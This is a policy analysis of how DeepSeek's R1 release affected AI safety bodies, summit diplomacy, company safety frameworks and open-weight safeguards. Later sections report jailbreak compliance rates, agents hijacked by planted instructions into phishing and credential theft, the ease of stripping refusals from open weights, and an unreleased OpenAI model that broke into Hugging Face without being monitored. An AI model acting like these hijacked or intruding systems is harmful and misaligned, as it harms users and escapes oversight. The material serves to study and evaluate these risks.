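This is decent evidence that Beijing was not running the race Washington described, but weaker evidence about secret plans. Transformer's author had also co-written a paper criticising the race narrative. Beijing did show signs of a harder line. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

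China published a global action plan in 2025 that called for international cooperation on developing and regulating AI. Samm Sacks, an American researcher who attended a meeting in Shanghai that summer, told Transformer that one participant said the American plan had made things harder for Chinese safety advocates at home. The participant blamed the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance, according to Sacks. This is a single second-hand remark, but it describes how race framing could lower precautions on both sides. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that China might feel compelled to race if this narrative takes hold, even if it was not racing before.

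### The four questions for race framing

Restraint between the United States and China was weak before R1 and did not get stronger afterwards. In the six months after R1's release, American officials and companies used the race as their standard argument for very different policies. The Action Plan came out six months and three days after the release.

Trump, Hawley, the House committee, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, cited DeepSeek. But the framing of AI as a race with China was much older, and Trump had made AI dominance official policy four days before the crash. R1 gave them a new example and probably added urgency. Its clearest direct products were Hawley's bill, which had no cosponsors at first, and the committee's report, which returned to the subject of export controls.

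Politicians were still describing AI as a race with China a year after the DeepSeek shock. In January 2026 Blake Moore, a Republican congressman, complained to colleagues that talk of winning the race had become "commonplace" and asked what strategies lay behind it. Roll Call found that Republicans used the race framing that year to argue for less regulation and more coal power, while Democrats used it to attack chip sales to China. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

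## Government safety bodies and the Paris summit

A government that fears losing the AI race has a reason to weaken its own safety bodies. In the four weeks after R1's release, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, the Paris summit met without "safety" in its title, and Britain removed the word from its AI institute's name. Politicians had settled much of this in 2023 and 2024, although the timing makes DeepSeek look responsible.

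| Decision | First public sign | Date taken | DeepSeek among the official reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking Biden's AI order | December 2023 | 20 January 2025 | No |
| Trump's replacement order | July 2024 | 23 January 2025 | No |
| Calling the Paris meeting an "Action" summit | July 2024 or earlier | Before R1 | No |
| US and British refusal to sign the Paris declaration | February 2025 | 11 February 2025 | No |
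| Withdrawing the EU's AI liability proposal | February 2025 | 11 February 2025 | No |
| Renaming the UK institute | February 2025 | 14 February 2025 | Not directly |
| Remaking the US institute | February 2025 (rumours) | 3 June 2025 | No |

### Biden's order and its replacement

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of powerful AI models to give the government their safety test results. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a national security law from the Korean War era (Defense One, 2024). In December 2023, Trump told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel the order on "Day One" (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024.

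Opponents of the order were already citing competition with China in 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted Andreessen, who had just endorsed Trump, complaining that Americans would "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China pressed ahead. His comparison of R1 with Sputnik six months later added an example to a view he already held.

On the day he took office, Trump kept his promise to cancel Biden's AI order. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, and the AI order was 59th on the list. Trump's stated reasons were diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation, and none concerned AI or China.

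The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) replaced Biden's order three days after its revocation. It required officials to review everything agencies had done because of the earlier order, and to suspend, revise or cancel whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. It also gave them 180 days to write an action plan, which the White House published on day 181. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), presented the new order as Trump "fulfilling his promise". Neither document mentions China or DeepSeek.

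Eric Gastfriend, who runs the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Fortune (2025) that agencies had frozen work on Biden's AI policies after the first order, before the second was issued. The duty to share test results had therefore lost its legal basis a week before the crash, so R1 cannot have been the cause. R1 did make the decision easier to defend afterwards, and David Sacks used it to do so.

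The revocation did not close the US AI Safety Institute, part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department. The institute could still test models under voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024. Unlike with a legal requirement, either company could choose to withdraw.

### How the summit lost the word "safety"

Britain held the first of these international meetings, the AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, and South Korea held the second in May 2024. By July 2024 France was calling the third the AI Action Summit. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the summit, told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so discouraged people from acting. She wanted concrete projects rather than another round of voluntary promises, and a meeting that offered something to countries without their own AI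 industry.

The change worried people in AI safety well before the summit opened. Neuillé (2025) pointed out in *From Safety To Action* that the subjects of the first two summits remained only as one of five themes, "trust". The other four were public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance.

France had sent these themes to the other EU governments on 26 November 2024, in a note that the Council of the European Union circulated as *AI Action Summit* (2024). The note also proposed three main results, all with close counterparts in the declaration that countries signed in February.

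| French plan, November 2024 | Paris declaration, February 2025 |
|---|---|
| A global platform to help all countries build up AI skills | A platform and incubator for public interest AI |
| More information, standards and investment for environmentally sustainable AI | An observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency |
| Clearer and more inclusive global governance | A global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, both under the UN |

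R1 came out between the two documents and seems to have changed very little. The EU's member states had agreed to endorse the declaration by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit began, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

### Who signed in Paris

The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the declaration with the names of 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China signed it, but the United States and Britain refused.

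Britain and the United States objected to the summit's text for quite different reasons. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* quotes a British spokesperson who complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on international institutions, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Agence Europe reported a vaguer British explanation, the "national interest", which leaves open the possibility that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington. Neither government cited DeepSeek or Chinese competition as a reason.

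The Paris declaration praises the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and notes the promises companies made there, but it doesn't add any new ones. CSIS's conclusion that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents is slightly too strong. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

On the summit's second day the European Commission also announced that it would withdraw a 2022 proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation, because it saw no prospect of agreement on the text. US Vice President JD Vance attacked European technology rules in a speech in Paris the same day, but the Commission must have drafted its plans before he spoke.

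### Vance's speech

Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told the leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. He made four main points:

1. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and other countries should choose the United States as their partner.
2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
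3. AI had to be free of ideological bias and censorship.
4. AI should make workers more productive without replacing them.

His most quoted line was that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also advised governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, because the rules might protect it from competitors. Fortune reported in 2024 that he had made that argument at a Senate hearing in July of that year, so it was not a response to R1.

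Vance never named DeepSeek or China. He called the United States the leader in AI, which suggests his government did not think it had just been overtaken. He warned against cheap technology that authoritarian governments subsidise and export, such as security cameras and 5G equipment, and added that people who aren't paying for a product are the product. Some listeners probably thought of DeepSeek's free app. If Vance did too, he was using DeepSeek to persuade allies to buy American, and he argued against safety rules on other grounds.

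Vance's speech ended less harshly than the headlines suggested. He said that not all safety concerns would be thrown out, but that the focus now had to be on opportunity, according to the full text posted by GitHub user lmmx as *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025).

### Bengio and the International AI Safety Report

The summit's organisers had access to the first full *International AI Safety Report*, a long document on risk published on 29 January 2025, two days after the crash. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in computer science, led the 96 experts who wrote it, and a panel with representatives of 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD advised them. The report deliberately made no policy recommendations. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* lists it among the summit's results. The experts had stopped writing on 5 December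 2024, so they could not take R1 into account.

Bengio gave his opinion of R1 in interviews instead. He told the *Guardian* that it meant a closer race, which was usually bad for safety, much as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model suggests. He described this as a danger but did not claim that any government or company had already cut its precautions because of R1.

Bengio also discussed DeepSeek with Fu Ying, a former Chinese ambassador to Britain, at an event just before the summit. Fu argued that open models are safer because anyone can inspect them. Bengio replied that criminals can use them too, but he accepted that it was easier to find problems in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT, the BBC reported. China was promoting open AI as a way to share the benefits with every country, according to Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

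The report had little influence on the summit's official programme. AI for Good, a UN initiative, described it as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred tools to rules. Fu joked that it was too long to read. It had more influence in London, where the technology secretary was soon citing it.

### Britain's institute gets a new name

Three days after Vance's speech, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He wanted the name to match what most people would expect such a body to do. Its scientists would study whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how AI might escape human control. They would not deal with freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias.

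The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, added that it had focused on security from the start. Its focus still narrowed somewhat. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* described safety as the wider term, which also covers misinformation from chatbots and AI's effects on society. A move to cybersecurity alone, however, would have excluded loss of control, which Kyle called potentially catastrophic. He cited Bengio's report on that point in Munich and again ten days later in a letter to a parliamentary committee.

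Kyle mentioned DeepSeek near the start of his speech as an example of how suddenly innovation can happen, but he did not give it as a reason for the new name. His promise to stay out of bias and free speech sounds much more like a response to Washington than to DeepSeek, since Trump's order of 23 January had demanded AI without ideological bias and Vance had just repeated the demand in Paris. Kyle never said he was responding to either man.

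R1 probably did influence another part of the announcement. Kyle praised American companies for taking the lead on security risks, then added to the institute's work by telling it to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". It would share the results with allies but not the public. He did not name any models, but R1 was the obvious candidate in February 2025.

### The American institute becomes CAISI

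CSIS reported that people at the Paris summit were already predicting the US institute would drop "safety" from its name as well. In March, *Wired* reported that outside researchers working with the institute had received new instructions that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and asked for work on reducing ideological bias.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would remain the companies' main government contact for voluntary testing and would still examine risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess AI systems from rival countries and check them for backdoors.

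Lutnick did not name DeepSeek, although he had attacked it at his confirmation hearing in January. R1 probably contributed to the new interest in foreign models. The dislike of the word "safety", like the complaints about censorship and bias, came from the programme Trump had campaigned on.

### What the renamed bodies did

Both bodies continued to test American models. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how the British and American teams had found weaknesses in its safeguards, which it then fixed. In July 2025 the British institute also announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, a subject well outside ordinary cybersecurity.

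Government safety bodies also tested Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and Kimi K3. Such tests can serve competition as well as safety, but they also give governments their own evidence about models whose developers have not agreed to cooperate with them. The voluntary arrangements of 2024 could not provide that evidence.

Other countries were still founding AI safety bodies. France announced an institute on 3 February 2025, two weeks after R1's release, as Neuillé noted. At the time of the summit, China presented a new body as its answer to calls for a Chinese safety institute, although CSIS observed that it worked somewhat differently from the British and American ones. Both announcements are evidence against the idea that R1 scared governments out of testing AI.

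The more serious losses were legal and diplomatic. The United States dropped its requirement that developers hand over their test results, and governments stopped using the summits to seek new safety promises from companies. Officials had prepared both changes before R1 appeared.

### The four questions for government safety bodies

This layer had changed a great deal by 20 July 2025. Biden's order had been revoked, both institutes had new names, and the main international meeting on AI had shifted its focus to investment and access.

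Of the decision-makers, only Kyle mentioned DeepSeek when announcing a decision, and he used it as an example of the pace of change. The others' silence is little evidence that R1 did not prompt their decisions, but the earlier plans are much stronger evidence. Trump had made his promise more than a year before R1 came out, and France had chosen the summit's name at least six months before. No earlier plan is known for the two renamings, so R1 might have contributed to them. The US election explains them better because it accounts for both their wording and their timing.

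Both institutes kept their new names and were still testing frontier models in the summer of 2026. R1 most likely led them to add Chinese models to their work, which strengthened this layer of safeguards at a time when American politics was weakening it.

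## AI companies' own safety commitments

After Trump revoked the duty to share test results, the United States relied more on AI companies' promises. The most detailed of these are in the companies' frontier safety frameworks. The three leading American developers had each published one before R1's release: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

### From threshold to protection

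Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the process for dealing with the risk of biological weapons has four steps:

1. OpenAI sets a threshold. A model has "High" capability if it gives meaningful help to someone with only basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021.
2. Testers examine the model before release. Automated tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might find a way past refusals.
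3. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.
4. If it has, OpenAI must add protections before release. It can train the model to refuse, watch for misuse or limit access to trusted users. It must also guard the weights against theft.

"Critical" capability is more dangerous still, and includes the ability to help an expert create a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known pathogens. At that level, OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out adequate protections. The company's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations, but a board committee oversees their decisions.

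These steps take time and money, and a rival that skips them can release sooner. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the company's new monitoring system added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitored. A company pays the full cost of such steps but shares the benefit, a lower chance of disaster, with everyone else. Frameworks are also voluntary, so a company under pressure can rewrite its own.

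### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI published the current version of its framework on 15 April 2025, 12 weeks after R1. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may now lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions:

1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has actually changed.
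2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements.
3. It must conclude that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI reasoned that an unprotected model elsewhere raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. Suppose a rival's model creates a 2% chance of a biological disaster each year, and OpenAI's protected model adds 0.1 percentage points. If weaker safeguards doubled the risk from OpenAI's model, the total would rise from 2.1% to 2.2%. Without the rival's model, the same change would double the total, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

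These invented numbers show why strict safeguards can seem pointless after someone else has released a dangerous model, especially if the safeguards also block legitimate biologists. But they show why that reasoning is dangerous, too. If five companies each raised its share from 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, the total would rise from 2.5% to 3%, although each company could call its own contribution small.

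Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) also quoted Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, who thought the clause showed that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. OpenAI included the fourth condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but the condition only stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer. If a rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would satisfy it, and any further restraint would have to come from the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

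The advisory group can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' dangerous models. OpenAI set no separate requirement to announce when the group does this.

The independent review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new text clearer than the old one but a weak commitment, because OpenAI didn't specify how certain it had to be that its safeguards would work.

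### Was the clause a response to DeepSeek?

OpenAI did not name DeepSeek in the framework or the announcement. It gave more general reasons for the update, including a growing number of companies with frontier models and advances in reasoning that made new abilities possible with less training. R1 was an example of both, and OpenAI had written about it at length to the White House a month earlier. But Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were also releasing reasoning models that spring.

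The idea was also older than R1. Anthropic had put a similar clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. The clause allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Even the policy's first version, from 2023, allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

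OpenAI had certainly read Anthropic's October 2024 policy, because it acknowledges in a footnote to its framework that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic's clause is therefore a more likely model for OpenAI's than anything DeepSeek did. R1 may have made the clause seem more urgent, but no public evidence shows that it did.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic

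Meta published its first safety framework on 3 February 2025, and Google DeepMind published the second version of its own the next day. Both came two weeks after R1's release, but companies had already agreed in Seoul to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, which began on 10 February. Google DeepMind (2025) mentioned the Seoul commitments in its announcement.

Google DeepMind recommended its protections to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. It did not attach conditions like OpenAI's. The company raised a security standard in version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

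Meta's thresholds already depended on what other tools could do, so it did not need a separate clause. It gave its most serious rating to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model might therefore lose that rating once a rival released an equally dangerous one.

Anthropic made the largest change, though not until February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The new version dropped that promise. Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that commitments by a single company made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

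Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its firmest promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, which could do the work of all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model in either of two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
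- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections. It will then hold back until its own are at least as good.

The first promise depends directly on Anthropic's lead over its rivals. If a Chinese company released a model close to Anthropic's best, as DeepSeek had done with R1, the promise would lapse even if the danger was unchanged. Few safeguards depend so openly on the shared premise of a lead, although this lead is over American companies as well as Chinese ones.

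### A rival releases a dangerous model

Suppose a rival publishes, without any protections, the weights of a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon. The other companies are each about to release an equally capable model.

| Framework | What the company could do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lower its requirements for biological risk | All four listed above |
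| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Release with its existing protections or better | Maintain those protections whatever rivals do |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Reconsider whether to adopt its own protocols | None specified |
| Meta, February 2025 | Argue that its model no longer uniquely enables a catastrophe | Assess what its model adds to existing tools |

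OpenAI's model would still count as High, because the comparison is with the tools of 2021, not the rival's model. OpenAI could easily test the rival's published weights and show that its own safeguards were stronger. Showing that weakening those safeguards added no meaningful risk would be hard. That claim would be plausible if attackers could get the same help from the free model, but not if OpenAI's model was easier to use or gave better advice.

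Anthropic would have less freedom to weaken its protections against this kind of misuse under its 2026 policy than under the older one, although critics attacked the rewrite as a retreat. It now promises to keep its current protections, or better ones, regardless of what competitors do. The retreat matters more at the next threshold, where a model could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such models even from well-resourced attackers, but itself promises only protections at least as strong as its current ones.

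### Have companies used these clauses?

No company is known to have lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses, and OpenAI would have had to announce doing so. R1 could hardly have triggered OpenAI's clause, because in April 2025 the company considered even its own best models too weak to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic feared that careful developers might one day pause while reckless ones continued, but its 2026 policy said this situation had "not yet arisen".

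Companies can also weaken a framework by rewriting it, without proving anything about a rival. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk to test for, and said it would deal with political manipulation through its terms of use and monitoring. The following month, Anthropic decided that one of its security standards did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that theft by insiders mattered little to the dangers the standard addressed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic's 2026 rewrite broke its commitments, and that some had stopped trusting any such promise.

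But frameworks have also slowed companies down. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in all Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. Separately, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

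Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible for the break-in because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI decided to revise its safety framework because of its own models' behaviour, not a rival's release.

### Faster releases and shorter tests

On the day of the crash, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". His post is the clearest evidence that DeepSeek changed an American company's plans, but it is less clear which releases he brought forward. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but he had already promised it for about the end of January. OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February and published the tool's safety report more than three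 weeks later.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. In the framework it published that month, it similarly argued that more frequent releases required tests that could keep pace. Automated tests can measure known dangers quickly and well, but they are less likely to find a danger that nobody thought to test for.

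Companies also released models without the expected safety reports. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one because the company did not consider it a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn such cases showed that "voluntary commitments only go so far".

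Most of this pressure would have existed without DeepSeek. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week that May, eight months before R1. In the ten weeks after R1, xAI, Anthropic and Google each released a model that competed with OpenAI's best. The *Financial Times* described OpenAI's hurry as part of a race with Google, Meta and xAI. Those companies competed for the same American customers, while many businesses and government agencies were reluctant to use a Chinese app. DeepSeek added to the pressure in January, but it cannot explain Google's late safety report in March.

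### OpenAI's return to open weights

DeepSeek's influence on OpenAI is clearest in OpenAI's decision to publish model weights again. On 31 January 2025 Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, though not all his colleagues agreed. In March he announced plans for an open-weight reasoning model. On 5 August OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman told CNBC that month that an important reason for the release, though not the only one, was that the world would otherwise have built mostly on Chinese open models.

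In July, Altman postponed the release to allow more safety tests, noting that the company could not take the weights back once they were published. The framework required testers to consider what an attacker could do by training the published model further. OpenAI therefore trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach the framework's High level.

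OpenAI also compared the model with other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, and found that it added only slightly to the biological abilities already available. The clause on rivals uses the same reasoning, although OpenAI did not need that clause for a model below the threshold. By this argument, an American company can release more capable models as Chinese open models improve.

### DeepSeek's own commitments

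DeepSeek was not among the 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments, although another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, was. In December 2024 DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments from China's AI Industry Alliance, an industry body with government backing. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses and be more open about their work, but the commitments did not include thresholds at which a company would have to withhold a model.

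The evaluation organisation METR listed 12 published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list includes the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework and frameworks from companies in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but none from DeepSeek.

DeepSeek published little about severe risks when it released R1. The version of its paper published in *Nature* in September 2025 included safety tests, and DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate compared with its competitors'. The tests mainly measured how often R1 gave harmful answers, not how much it would help someone trying to make a weapon. The *South China Morning Post* reported that month that DeepSeek had also tested its models' ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but had not published the results. Outsiders therefore could not check whether DeepSeek would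 notice that a model had become dangerous, or how the company would respond.

### The four questions for company commitments

AI companies changed their safety commitments within six months of R1's release. OpenAI gave itself the right to adjust its requirements in response to rivals and removed persuasion from the risks its framework covers, and some companies released models before the safety reports were ready. But Google DeepMind strengthened parts of its framework, and Meta published its first.

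Altman cited DeepSeek when he promised earlier releases, and Chinese competition when he explained the open-weight models. None of the companies cited DeepSeek when changing their safety frameworks. Most of these changes continued earlier trends, since Anthropic's 2024 clause, the Seoul deadline and the hurried tests of GPT-4o all came before R1. DeepSeek probably sped up some releases, but the pressure from American rivals was more constant.

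OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 framework when it rated Astra as Critical in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. By then companies were no longer completely free to rewrite their promises, because California and the European Union required large developers to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with these laws, covers harmful manipulation, a risk close to the one it had dropped from its voluntary framework.

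American rivals have also begun to cooperate. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic activated part of its safety policy in November 2026, shortly before its stock market listing. Later that month, as Amodei argued for slower frontier development, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety work could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

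## Safeguards that depend on keeping model weights closed

Anthropic could pause the release of its newest models in November 2026 because it still held their weights. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't control the copies other people have made, even if it later regrets releasing that version.

### What a company loses when people can download the weights

People use a closed model through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. Every prompt and answer passes through computers the company controls, and five common protections depend on that.

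| Protection | While the company runs the model | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The company can scan prompts and answers for misuse | The prompts never reach the company |
| Account bans | It can cut off a customer who misuses the model | The user doesn't need an account |
| Restricted access | It can reserve risky abilities for people it has checked | Everyone with the file has the same abilities |
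| Later fixes | It can correct a fault for all users at once | Old copies keep the fault unless their owners replace them |
| Withdrawal | It can switch the model off | The copies keep working |

Soon after R1's release, Amodei gave an example in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. He suggested that an American company could rent a powerful model to Chinese users for drug research but block anyone who asked it how to make a hydrogen bomb or find nuclear submarines. The company can block these users only if it can see their questions.

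Refusals are partly an exception. A developer trains them into the weights, so they come with the download, but anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that this takes little effort and that current defences are inadequate. Gomes points out that closed models have the same weakness if the company lets customers retrain them. The company can, though, inspect the training examples and close the customer's account.

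Earlier updates to the *International AI Safety Report* described checks on a model's prompts, internal computations and answers as separate layers. A customer has to get past each one, but someone with the weights can run the model without any of them. Engineers would call the company's control of the weights the coupling factor, because all three checks depend on it. Adding a fourth check on the same servers would not help against someone who has the weights.

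Some protection remains because R1 is too big for most people's computers. Its 671 billion parameters take up roughly 670 gigabytes at one byte each, and an H800 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running R1 takes at least nine of them. Many users therefore use R1 through a cloud company, which can monitor them. But they can switch to a company that doesn't, or rent nine H800s themselves for $18 an hour, at the hourly rate of $2 per chip that DeepSeek assumed.

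### What R1 added to earlier open models

Meta had already published the weights of several strong models before January 2025. Alibaba had released the weights of an early, weaker reasoning model in November 2024, and DeepSeek had released those of V3 in December. But anyone who wanted reasoning as good as o1's still had to get it from OpenAI, which could refuse requests and ban accounts. DeepSeek's release of R1's weights ended that dependence less than two months after the full release of o1.

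R1 also showed users the reasoning behind its answers, which Taboga describes as unusual at the time. This made its outputs useful for training other models, which its licence allowed.

DeepSeek published its training recipe along with the weights. Within five days the team in Hong Kong had repeated part of it on a much smaller model. Even if DeepSeek could have recalled every copy of R1, other developers could have applied the recipe to a different base model.

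The six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs weakened the remaining protection that cloud companies provided. They range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and the smallest can run on an ordinary laptop. In DeepSeek's tests, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for R1, which is about 20 times as large. Gomes notes that free tools now let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can watch what they do.

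Regulators can miss models like these if they judge risk by training compute. Gomes explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, which brings stricter duties. Epoch AI estimated that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, and R1's additional training was small by comparison, so R1's total was little more than a third of the threshold. Removing a model's refusals takes negligible compute, so regulators could never detect it with this kind of threshold.

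### How DeepSeek's models did in safety tests

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said Anthropic had tested DeepSeek's models for national security risks by checking whether they would produce information about biological weapons that people could not find through Google or easily in textbooks. He said they did worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing this information.

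Amodei gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many questions Anthropic asked or how much worse DeepSeek did than the next model. Anthropic's submission to the White House a month later made the slightly milder claim that R1 answered most such questions. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can fail to answer a question without refusing it. The figures also matter because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and was using the result to argue for government testing.

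The US government's tests provide some. In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI also compared the safety of DeepSeek's models with that of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. DeepSeek's results were much worse:

- **Malicious requests:** When testers used a common method of getting round refusals, R1's May update complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
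- **Hijacked agents:** An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as handling email. Agents built on the May update were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that someone had planted to divert them. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
- **Political claims:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

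CAISI considered the May update the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, so the original R1 presumably did no better. Its announcement does not include the number of requests it tested. The gap between 94% and 8% is too wide to be due to chance in any reasonably large test, but it is not a clean comparison of open and closed models because the weights of gpt-oss are also open. Much of the gap probably reflects how much effort each developer put into training its models to refuse, and DeepSeek could have done more of that and still published R1.

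The hijacking result matters mainly to DeepSeek's own users. When a business's agent leaks passwords, the fault in the model harms the business, whereas someone who asks for help with a weapon wants the model to comply.

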